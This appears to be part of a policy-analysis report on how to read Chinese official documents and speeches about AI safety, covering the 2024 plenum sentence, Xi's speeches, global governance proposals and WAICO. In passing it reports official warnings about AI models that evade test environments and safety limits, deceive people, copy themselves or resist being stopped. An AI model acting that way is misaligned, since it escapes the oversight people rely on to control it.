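The contrast was sharpest after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on American laboratories to slow frontier AI development. On 14 September *China Daily* described this and similar appeals by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reported. The paper compared the three companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. According to Trivium China, it also called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The nationalist *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook".

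These English-language papers were playing the alarm down for foreigners, which is close to the opposite of what the critics predict. But they attacked the Americans' motives more than the idea that AI is dangerous. *Global Times* itself argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun came nearer to dismissing the danger when he condemned "fearmongering".

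Guo sounded different a day later. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to Framework 3.0, which had come out the day before. On 16 September, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduced the framework favourably. An analyst who quoted only the paper's editorial would have concluded that Beijing dismissed the danger, while one who quoted only the later piece would have concluded that Beijing took it seriously.

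The framework was not a reply to Amodei. TC260 could hardly have prepared a bilingual document of about 130 pages in a few days, and it had also released the previous versions in September. That September schedule also weakens the theory that TC260 wrote version 3.0 for Xi's meeting with Donald Trump later that month, although officials were clearly happy to use the document then.

Chinese officials had warned of similar dangers before the quarrel began. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments, evade safety limits and attack real-world systems, according to CNA. Since Chinese developers answer to the CAC, they had reason to treat this as a hint about future checks. *AI Safety in China* headlined its 10 September issue with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks. The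 security minister, Chen Yixin, then wrote in a government outlet that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen was warning about a foreign threat, so this is poor evidence that he worries about AI escaping everyone's control.

The most revealing text to compare with the *China Daily* editorial is Zeng's article of 30 September in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Party officials. Two weeks earlier, *China Daily* had mocked the American appeals and treated their proposal as an American trick. Zeng made a similar but milder proposal, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until its controllability was assured. According to Colville, he also wanted people to remain involved whenever AI improves itself, and warned against putting competition before governance.

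Zeng's proposal would burden Chinese companies less than Amodei's, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Other influential people in China do not share his urgency. According to The Korea Times, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said developers might need to "speed up their pace" to feel them. CAICT similarly reasons that the danger seems less pressing because the technology is immature.

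### Are domestic texts more sincere?

Concern about loss of control appears in Chinese on the regulator's website, in a newspaper for Party officials and in reports for industry, so the paired texts do not support the claim that it exists only for foreigners. They do support the narrower criticism that foreigners hear more about human survival and less about how low some Chinese institutions rank the danger.

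Domestic texts are not always candid, however. Officials write for their superiors and often repeat approved phrases. *AI Safety in China* inferred concern about loss of control from Chen Yixin's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an earlier essay. That inference is weak because, as Sheehan noted, leaders who called for "controllable" AI had long seemed to mean national control.

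Experts also have budgets and projects to defend. CAICT's January report tells companies they need shared safety tests, industry standards and a database of vulnerabilities, and CAICT is involved in producing all three. Zeng runs an institute that would benefit if officials took his advice. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at a state academy, argued in a Chinese journal that the State Council should have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. *AI Safety in China* reports that he was arguing for a comprehensive AI law, partly because it would give China more influence over global rules. These people may be sincere, but the fact that they wrote in Chinese does not prove it.

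Texts for domestic readers can also play down risks to maintain enthusiasm for AI. The government wants officials and companies to adopt AI quickly, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, would not help that campaign by ranking loss of control first. Its low ranking of that risk may be its honest judgement, but it also suits the government's aims.

A statement against its author's interest is better evidence than one that is merely written in Chinese. CAICT admitted in its November report that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese ones mostly check compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT runs such tests itself, so it had little reason to invent this.

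In May 2026 three government bodies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. According to CNA, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the world's first of its kind. The standard would be much stronger evidence of official concern than another warning in either language if its final text makes companies prove they can stop an agent that resists them, and if the CAC blocks products that fail.

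## How much can one line in a Party document show?

A mandatory standard would be strong evidence of official concern, but analysts of Chinese policy often have much weaker evidence. Since July 2024, many have relied on one sentence from the Party's Central Committee. The committee holds full meetings, called plenums, once or twice a year, and the third plenum of each five-year term usually sets economic and social policy. On 18 July 2024, the Third Plenum adopted the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), a long decision that includes a short instruction to regulate AI *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Ng, of Concordia, called it one of the strongest public signals so far that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety.

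### Twelve characters in English

The Chinese sentence is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. It names no agency, deadline or type of risk.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 建立 | *jianli* | establish, set up |
| 人工智能 | *rengong zhineng* | artificial intelligence |
| 安全 | *anquan* | safety, security |
| 监管 | *jianguan* | supervise and manage; oversight, regulation |
| 制度 | *zhidu* | system, institution, set of rules |

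Translators have to make at least three choices, and the most important is how to translate *anquan*. They also have to decide whether *zhidu* means one system or several, since Chinese nouns have no plural, and whether *jianguan* means "oversight", which may be little more than watching, or "regulation", which suggests rules and penalties.

Sheehan thought the official English was rather loose and offered a more direct version, and China Media Project used almost the same words. Other translators preferred "security". Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used it in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, its English version of a Party study guide. The Chinese economists Zhang and Li (2025) also used "security" in the English title of their article about the sentence, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence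 Security Regulator System in China*.

| Version | English | What a reader might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Official | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Bodies that monitor AI and prevent accidents |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | A regulator with rules on accidents and misuse |
| Interpret: China | "We must establish an AI security regulatory system" | Rules against hacking, theft or threats to the state |

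Someone at a Western AI company who reads "safety" will probably think of the British and American safety institutes, and may conclude that Beijing wants to test models for dangerous abilities. If the word were "security" instead, the same person could conclude that the Party was tightening its control over a strategic technology. Concordia's rule for ambiguous cases, set out in *The State of AI Safety in China*, would produce "AI safety/security". That translation shows readers that they shouldn't jump to either conclusion, but they still need other evidence to choose between them.

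Concordia AI pointed out that the official translators chose "safety" here, although translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The translators, who work for the Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature, varied the English word by context. In the same part of the decision they wrote "cybersecurity" and, for biological risks, "biosafety and biosecurity". Their choice is fairly good evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to read the sentence, but poor evidence of how Chinese officials understood it, since they read it in Chinese.

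### Next to food, drugs and cyberattacks

The sentence's position in the document helps readers interpret it more than its translation does. According to Sheehan, it falls in a large section on national security, under a heading about public security governance. That subsection also covers emergency response, disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological risks. The sentence on AI comes immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity.

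Sheehan inferred that Party leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean AI-generated content, because the decision covers that briefly in a separate section. China Media Project presented the new regulatory system as "in line with" the decision's call for better management of generative AI. Its readers could easily mistake the two passages for one policy.

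Sheehan's reading of the layout is more careful, but the subjects listed near AI support only a weak conclusion about catastrophe. Public safety problems range from contaminated milk powder to an epidemic that kills millions. The leaders put AI on a list that includes both kinds of danger and did not say which kind AI resembled.

### What officials learned from the study guide

Two Party publishing houses compiled the study guide, one under the Propaganda Department and one under the Organization Department. Question 97 is about why China needs the new system, and the answer gives three reasons: AI is developing rapidly, good economic growth requires regulation, and China wants to take part in global AI governance and lead it.

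The guide names four specific dangers: AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The State Council had listed much the same dangers in its 2017 AI plan, years before ChatGPT. The compilers did not mention loss of control, biological weapons or human extinction. They did not mention forbidden political content either, which counts against the view that the sentence was about censorship.

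Other passages are more forceful. The compilers warned of risks that are hard to foresee, rejected the approach of "development first, governance later", and told officials to give up growth that sacrifices *anquan*. These passages could apply equally well to catastrophic risk or to a badly tested medical chatbot.

Interpret: China's translation of the guide calls the 2023 British summit the "AI Security Summit", although its English name was the AI Safety Summit. In the Chinese text, the summit's name contains the same term, AI *anquan*, as the sentence in the decision. An official who read the guide would have seen that term used for both China's new system and a foreign meeting about frontier AI. The compilers also applied it to European regulation and American standards, which suggests a broad meaning that includes frontier risks.

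The translators also rendered the same Chinese words in two ways within Question 97, writing "AI safety" in the heading and "AI security" in the sentence below it. A researcher who searched the English text for "AI safety" would find the heading but miss nearly all of the explanation.

Ng said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, had co-edited the official study materials. Her description closely matches Question 97, but Interpret: China credits the guide containing it to teams at the two publishers. She may have meant another volume with similar wording. Until someone compares the books, the answer to Question 97 is best treated as an approved explanation by Party editors, not as Xi's own words.

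Sheehan found a commentary in the *People's Daily* that came closer to Western concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. A newspaper commentary has less authority than the decision, but this one shows that at least some writers for the Party's main newspaper connected the sentence with frontier AI.

### Alarm, routine or an open mandate?

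Ng reasonably takes the sentence as a sign that top leaders were concerned about AI. Xi had already called for human control of AI in October 2023, and prominent scientists who advised the government had warned of extinction. But the sentence doesn't necessarily show that leaders were worried about catastrophe, and the study guide mostly points to more ordinary problems.

The best evidence for a routine reading comes from the CAC, the internet regulator. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, told the state news agency Xinhua how he would apply the plenum's decision to cyberspace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and named leaks of personal information, false information and violations of intellectual property as the misuses to prevent. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models. Zhuang's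 interpretation is more informative than most commentary because he could put it into practice. It also weakens Sheehan's confident claim about content, because the regulator treated preventing false information as part of carrying out the decision, even if Party leaders did not have it in mind.

Writers at other institutions read the same sentence differently. In December 2024 a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay that cited the decision and called AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years". According to Concordia AI, the essay recommended preventing the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also listed developing more slowly than other countries as a risk, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control. Zhang and Li, who work at a state institute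 of industrial economics, argued that the new system would help remove institutional constraints and release economic growth.

A regulator, a security think tank and two economists could each find support for their own work in the sentence, so it makes most sense as an open mandate. It is harder to tell whether Party leaders left it open on purpose. Sheehan noted that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI, and a vague sentence let the leaders avoid choosing among them. But a decision that covers everything from housing to elder care has little room for detail on any subject, so the sentence may be no vaguer than the rest of the document.

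### A procedure for weighing a line

Readers can weigh this sentence, or any other from a Chinese official document, by checking six things in order.

1. **Rank.** Find out who issued the document and who has to obey it. A Central Committee decision binds the whole Party and outranks anything a single ministry issues.
2. **Wording.** Search earlier documents for the same phrase. If officials have used it for years, its appearance says little about a change of mind. "Safe, reliable and controllable" is an old phrase, for example. What Concordia found new in July 2024 was that leaders had made oversight of AI safety a national priority.
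3. **Context.** Read the surrounding paragraphs in Chinese, and note which subjects the writers grouped together.
4. **Explanation.** Look for study guides, official commentaries and interviews with the people who will carry out the policy. Note the rank of each author too.
5. **Repetition.** Check whether other officials use the line later, and whether they do so at home as well as abroad.
6. **Action.** Look for money, staff and binding rules, and make sure that they came after the line and not before it.

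An analyst can finish the first four checks within weeks of publication, but repetition and action may take years. Until then, an analyst can usually conclude no more than what the leaders want. Action deserves the most weight in predicting how companies will behave. A modest rule that keeps an untested model off the market would be better evidence of their future behavior than a Politburo slogan.

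The checks also help catch lines that disappear from later documents. For example, according to Ng, TC260's February 2024 warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself was missing from the draft national standard that May.

### What followed the plenum sentence

Chinese leaders repeated the idea in early 2025. On 25 February the government issued a new national emergency response plan, its first since 2005, and Concordia AI found that it listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on public safety at which Xi again grouped AI with disasters, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. This supports Sheehan's reading of the context, since leaders were treating AI as a public safety problem in domestic documents that foreigners had little reason to read.

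Several other developments in 2024 probably didn't result from the sentence, though they may look as if they did. Shanghai set up its AI safety laboratory on 8 July 2024, ten days before the Central Committee adopted the decision. Regulators registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, but under rules from 2023. TC260 published its first AI safety framework that September to implement Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing's safety institute opened on 3 September, less than seven weeks after the plenum, so its founders had probably begun planning it beforehand.

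In its review of 2024, Concordia AI wrote that the Party's instruction would "certainly be implemented" and asked whether this would speed up a national AI law or change government institutions. The prediction was unlikely to fail, because almost any new standard could count as implementing such a vague sentence. Whether the instruction would speed up the law was a much better test, and so far it mostly has not. In March 2025 the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Later that year AI Safety in China judged that the law was still under consideration but not urgent, and that smaller, targeted rules would come first. In October 2026 the newsletter by Wagner and Lindblad still listed draft laws written by experts among its secondary topics.

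Institutions changed a little more. In 2026 TC260 created its working group on AI safety, officials warned about loss of control over AI agents, and work began on the mandatory standard for agents. These steps bring the regulators closer to the concern Ng saw in 2024. But they came roughly two years later, after AI agents had become much more capable and had attacked real systems abroad, so they may reflect what officials learned in between. ChinaTalk also reported that independent safety work still had almost no money.

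Sheehan's first interpretation has therefore held up best. In August 2024 he wrote that the Party saw AI as a large-scale public safety issue and planned to act, but that the risks and remedies were unclear. Ng's broader claim about concern among top leaders also looks sound, as long as readers don't take it to mean that they had put catastrophic risk first.

### "Always under human control", 2021

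The September 2021 norm to "ensure that AI is always under human control" would have been weak evidence at the time that China's leaders were worried about frontier AI. An expert committee of the science ministry issued it as non-binding ethical guidance. Xi had asked for "controllable" AI since 2018, but the emphasis on human control was more specific, and Sheehan later called it the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy. But the phrase could apply to a driver taking over from a self-driving car as well as to an AI system that resists shutdown. A careful analyst in 2021 could still have concluded that some government advisers cared about human control.

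The line became much more important as Chinese leaders repeated it. After Xi adopted almost the same words in October 2023, China's vice minister of science stressed human control at the British summit. Premier Li Qiang called it a red line at Davos in January 2024, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi mentioned it in an interview during the legislature's annual session that March. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi said again that AI should always remain under human control.

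Most of these statements were for foreign audiences, so they show a settled diplomatic position more clearly than a domestic priority. Some domestic evidence comes from the second version of TC260's voluntary framework, which put human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI and called for people to keep final decision-making authority (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But five years after the norm, the rule most likely to make a company prove that people can stop its AI was still a draft standard for agents.

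The 2021 line can look more prophetic in hindsight than it was, because analysts trace the phrases that presidents later adopted and tend to forget those that nobody repeated, such as the 2017 plan's reference to "robot alienation". The later history shows that the wording mattered, but not that the committee was thinking about catastrophe when it wrote the norm.

### Xi and the Politburo, April 2025

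On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening AI development and regulation", with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi's remarks to the Politburo have very high authority, but the public did not see the remarks themselves. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, made this point in a DigiChina forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She said that Xi's richest speeches on AI had come from such sessions and that outsiders saw only summaries. The people who prepare a summary decide what to leave out, so the absence of a subject from the summary is weak evidence that Xi ignored it.

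The Xinhua summary includes a call for a better regulatory system and for AI that is "beneficial, *anquan* and fair". It gives much more attention to China's weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and to addressing them by developing advanced chips and basic software, using the country's plentiful data and supporting the industry with public policy. Xinhua's headline omits "regulation", although it was half of the session's official subject, and stresses self-reliance, practical applications and "healthy and orderly development".

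The summary also called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, which the Party had been moving toward for months. The CAC's director had promised emergency-response standards for AI in August 2024, and the national emergency plan had included AI two months before the session. Xi's remarks gave an existing policy more authority but added little to it, though an analyst could easily have taken the call for these systems as a new sign of alarm.

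Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the summary one of twelve required texts for staff and students that May. Gao Wen, the scientist behind the 2021 warning about catastrophic AI, wrote one of the optional texts, an article on how China should seize the historic opportunity of AI. One university cannot represent the whole country, but its reading list fits the summary's emphasis on development.

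State media later used stronger language, mentioning "loss of control" after another study session of the top leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* (February 2026). In July 2026, Xi gave a rare public speech on AI in Shanghai and asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". Arcesati saw in the speech a vision of people working with machine intelligence, with high hopes for economic growth. Both the hopes and the call for human control are consistent with the April summary.

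Later action has clearly confirmed the summary's emphasis on development. In August 2025, four months after the session, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through the economy. The request for warning and emergency systems has led to less action that binds developers. China revised its Cybersecurity Law later in 2025 to mention AI, but the revision gave developers no new duties.

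## Why do analysts read China's global AI governance proposals differently?

Analysts disagree about whether China's global AI governance proposals are an opening for cooperation on AI risk or a bid for influence in developing countries. Language should cause less trouble here than it did with the Party's July 2024 sentence, which was written for Chinese officials and which translators have argued over. The proposals are longer, and the Foreign Ministry publishes them in English.

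### Two proposals and a speech

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General five days later, as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023) records. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), makes eleven suggestions.

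The second proposal, the 13-item *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), came out at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI pointed out that the conference issued it, not the central government, so it has less authority than Xi's own Initiative. Xi first appeared at WAIC in person a year later, and *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) covers many of the same subjects.

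| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should keep AI under human control | "Controllability", with no mention of human control | AI should be "always under human control" |
| Testing | Tests and rules that depend on the level of risk | Adds shared information about threats and emergency response | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
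| Sovereignty | AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | One of six guiding principles | AI should not erode other countries' cultures |
| Open access | AI technology available on open-source terms | Open flow of "non-sensitive" resources | "Open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" |
| Blocs and barriers | Against "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | Against "overstretching" national security |
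| Development | Equal rights to develop AI; aid for poorer countries | Joint laboratories, training and infrastructure | 5,000 training places over five years |

Neither proposal asks any country to slow down. The closest thing to a request for restraint is a sentence in the Initiative about being "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Neither mentions biological weapons or AI that copies itself, though the Initiative warns of misuse by terrorists.

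The English version of the Initiative uses "security" throughout and never "safety". It even refers to "ensuring social security", which English readers could take to mean pensions. The Action Plan uses "safety" many times and includes an item on the governance of AI safety. Both words probably translate *anquan*, so the change may only reflect a translator's habit. The added provisions on emergencies and threat information are better evidence of a change in substance.

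### "Always under human control"

Sheehan of Carnegie treated Xi's 2023 phrase about human control as one of several signs that scientists' fears had reached China's leaders. Daniel Remler of CNAS, who wrote *Red Lines*, reads Chinese talk of control differently. He considers China's AI rules a tool of political control that keeps AI systems visible to the state and supportive of the Party.

Both men could cite the same sentence, in which China asks developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Records that help an inspector find out why an AI agent attacked a hospital could also help the police find out who asked a chatbot about Tiananmen. Because the wording is consistent with both readings, the two men disagree mostly about China's motives.

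Remler infers the motive from China's domestic rules, which require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values". He adds that the second version of TC260's safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. Checking how a government uses a term at home makes sense, but the same version of the framework made preventing loss of control a principle, which Remler leaves out of that passage. The domestic evidence suggests that Chinese regulators want political control and also worry about losing control of AI systems.

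Translation matters more for Xi's 2026 speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute told DigiChina's forum on the speech that Xi had explicitly used the Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控). She called it his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. The phrase does not appear in the official English version of the passage on risk. There, Xi speaks of preventing "abuses and malicious use" and of keeping AI under human control, so anyone who relied on the English would have missed the mention that Arcesati considered newest.

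Arcesati still thought it unclear whether China's leaders shared the worries of foreign safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The best hint she found that they did was Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, translated the same pair of words as "internal" and "external", and thought they overlapped with Western worries about misaligned AI and misuse. She probably read too much into the words. The second term, *yansheng*, is also the name of a class of risks in TC260's framework, so Xi may just have been using the regulators' vocabulary.

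Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group relied more on where Xi placed safety in his speech than on his wording. She told the same forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list, but Xi made it the second of his four main points. She saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, and suggested that Beijing took the dangers of advanced models more seriously now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. She did not claim to know whether the shift was sincere.

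### Who would do the testing?

The sharpest disagreement about the testing clauses is between two analysts who both favour engagement and attended the same conference. Their separate accounts appear in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American organisation that takes part in unofficial talks with China.

Paul Triolo, who had helped translate the 2017 plan, saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking on safety within a year. He described a growing division of labour in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the tools to test advanced models, while groups at Tsinghua and in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The lab trains large models itself, which gives it skills that outside testers find hard to acquire.

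Alvin Wang Graylin came back with a less hopeful account. His contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The companies treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He thought Chinese officials would be more receptive to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

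Triolo mainly described research institutes and what their leaders presented, while Graylin drew on people close to regulators and companies. Both accounts can be accurate, since an institute can build excellent tests that no regulator requires. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to a company's model before release. Graylin's sources are more useful for predicting what companies will do, though readers can't check what they told him.

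A smaller problem is that Concordia's summary of the Action Plan, though accurate about the content, omits context that a hawkish reader would point to. The summary lists "shared platforms for mutually recognized AI safety testing" among the plan's safety provisions and concludes that the plan signals strong support for measures such as joint testing. In the official English text, those platforms appear in the item on helping developing countries, between joint laboratories and training programmes. A platform on which countries accept one another's test results could reduce risk, but it could also help Chinese companies sell approved products abroad.

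Graylin did find one specific opening. Several Chinese contacts, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear watchdog. He also described a proposal for shared definitions of AI incidents and shared procedures for reporting them, based on a 1972 agreement meant to prevent collisions at sea between the American and Soviet navies while they remained adversaries.

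### Sovereignty and the Shanghai organisation

Remler argues that the two proposals make state sovereignty "the organizing principle" of global AI governance, an international version of the Party's control at home. That claim is stronger than the texts support. Sovereignty is one of six principles in the Action Plan and the subject of one of the Initiative's eleven suggestions. The Initiative applies it mainly to companies that supply AI to other countries, which would include Chinese ones. Remler also accuses Beijing of using the United Nations to exclude non-governmental organisations, but the Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes and "civil organizations". He relies more on China's conduct than on these documents for evidence.

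China's conduct gives his view some support. In 2023 China backed discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but it then founded a separate one in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the body at WAIC in July 2025, when Concordia judged that there were too few details to assess its likely impact. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed.

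The organisation has grown since then. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. But WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

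Alex Colville, in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, argued that WAICO's lack of powerful members helps Beijing, because China can set the agenda when no other member has comparable AI systems. He described an existing Chinese-backed AI centre for Southeast Asia, based in Malaysia, as a showcase for Chinese products and standards and a base for private lobbying. His account of that centre is better evidence of what WAICO might do than its founding agreement, which promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" but would allow almost any programme.

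Graylin set out two interpretations. In the competitive one, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO would provide much the same training and computing power as a fund that the UN Secretary-General had proposed, so the two could work together. He thought the first was right about China's intentions and the second about WAICO's work, and recommended that Western governments take part as observers.

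Xi's pledges at WAIC fit both interpretations. They all concerned development rather than severe AI risks: 5,000 training places over five years, application centres with regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. But the training places amount to only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which is probably too few to make many governments dependent on China.

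Developing countries may also want what China is offering. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argued that officials in Washington tend to dismiss lines such as Xi's call to protect the diversity of civilisations, but that they were not his main audience. She doubted that Beijing would apply the principle everywhere, citing Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

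### Open source, with conditions

China has added conditions to its support for open access. In 2023 it called for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. The 2025 plan limited the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. In July 2026 the official summary of the WAIC meeting, Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), asked countries to develop open-source communities "in a responsible manner" and to respect the "independent choices of enterprises".

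In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Colville took the last condition to mean that a company could keep a model private if giving it away would bankrupt the company. His claim that Xi used a slogan and did not mention open source as such is a little too strong. In the Chinese text in People's Daily (2026), half of the slogan is *kaiyuan*, the ordinary word for open source, though the slogan contains no promise about the most powerful models.

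Other analysts put more weight on the political benefits of openness. Colville reports that Sheehan thinks these benefits are too great for the Party to give up. Loke sees openness as a long-term strategy that includes sharing knowledge and infrastructure, so the release of any particular model matters little to her argument. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He says China's embrace of open AI is real but depends on conditions that may not last. These analysts disagree less about Xi's words than about what would happen if openness became expensive or dangerous.

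The early evidence is mixed. Alibaba had kept its Qwen-3.7 model private, but two days after Xi's speech it said Qwen-3.8 would be open. Colville thinks the speech was the likely reason. But Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggested that officials might not have told them about any limits yet, that the government might be divided, or that the limits might be narrower than the reports implied.

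### Security and export controls

In the paragraph where he called for human control, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". An engagement-oriented analyst can accurately quote the first half of the paragraph, and a hawkish analyst the second.

The second half almost certainly refers to American export controls. But La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* went too far in writing that Xi had openly criticised restrictions on semiconductors, since he mentioned neither chips nor American policy. Better evidence comes from the Initiative's earlier complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" and from Chinese contacts who told Graylin that export controls and blacklists had become their main grievance.

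Some of those contacts also argued that the controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of chips test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Colville, who does not, also attributes the weak safety of some Chinese models partly to the shortage of computing power. More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing, since researchers who prioritize building models over testing them when chips are scarce might do the same with extra chips.

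### Different risks and no limits

Chan and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reject the idea that China must either share Western fears about AI or be pretending to. Chan says Chinese policymakers have mostly worried about other things, such as deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that discuss Taiwan freely, emotional dependence on AI, and unrest that could threaten the Party. He sees limited signs that they are becoming more concerned about cyberattacks and runaway AI, partly because of this year's incidents involving American models.

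Chan explains the difference by timing. Some American executives expect AI systems to start improving themselves very rapidly, perhaps soon. Chan says Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI, but expect that point to be a long way off because they have less computing power. If so, a slowdown would make them lose a chance to catch up, in exchange for protection from a danger they don't expect soon. Chan gives no source for what the companies believe, but CAICT ranks loss of control low for similar reasons. His argument also implies that US export controls may delay Chinese concern about the danger by delaying Chinese progress.

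Schaefer emphasizes China's refusal to treat its own progress as the problem more. She told DigiChina's forum to expect more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. She also sees open models as a rare chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. About 70% of modified models on Hugging Face now have a Chinese base model, according to the summary of her podcast interview with Trivium China.

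Schaefer's view of WAICO is close to Colville's. She calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global governance, but adds that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been particularly successful. An analyst can therefore accept that China worries about AI without trusting its diplomacy.

This third reading fits the two proposals best. In them, China asks for risk tests and human control, but it also claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI and objects to anyone obstructing that development. Engagement-oriented analysts have to play down the clauses about rights and obstruction, and hawkish analysts have to play down the ones about safety. But the third reading is less precise than it seems, because if Beijing can worry about any mixture of risks, almost any new Chinese rule will appear to confirm the reading.

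### What each reading predicted

| Reading | What it would lead one to expect | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An opening for cooperation | Joint tests, shared warnings and safety work at WAICO | A new voluntary framework and a draft mandatory standard for agents, both Chinese; WAICO not yet fully operational |
| A bid for influence | More members from developing countries, and exports of Chinese products and standards | WAICO grew from 29 to 38 founding members; three Chinese ministries published international AI plans |
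| Different risks, no limits | Stricter rules at home, continued open releases and no slowdown | The same framework and draft standard; Alibaba's return to open release; Beijing's rejection of a coordinated slowdown |

The hawkish prediction has held up so far, but it was also the easiest to fulfil, since a new international body nearly always looks for members. The cooperative prediction also depended on other governments acting, so slow progress does not show that China was insincere. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation is weak evidence for either side, because China gave up nothing by making it and American acceptance was unlikely.

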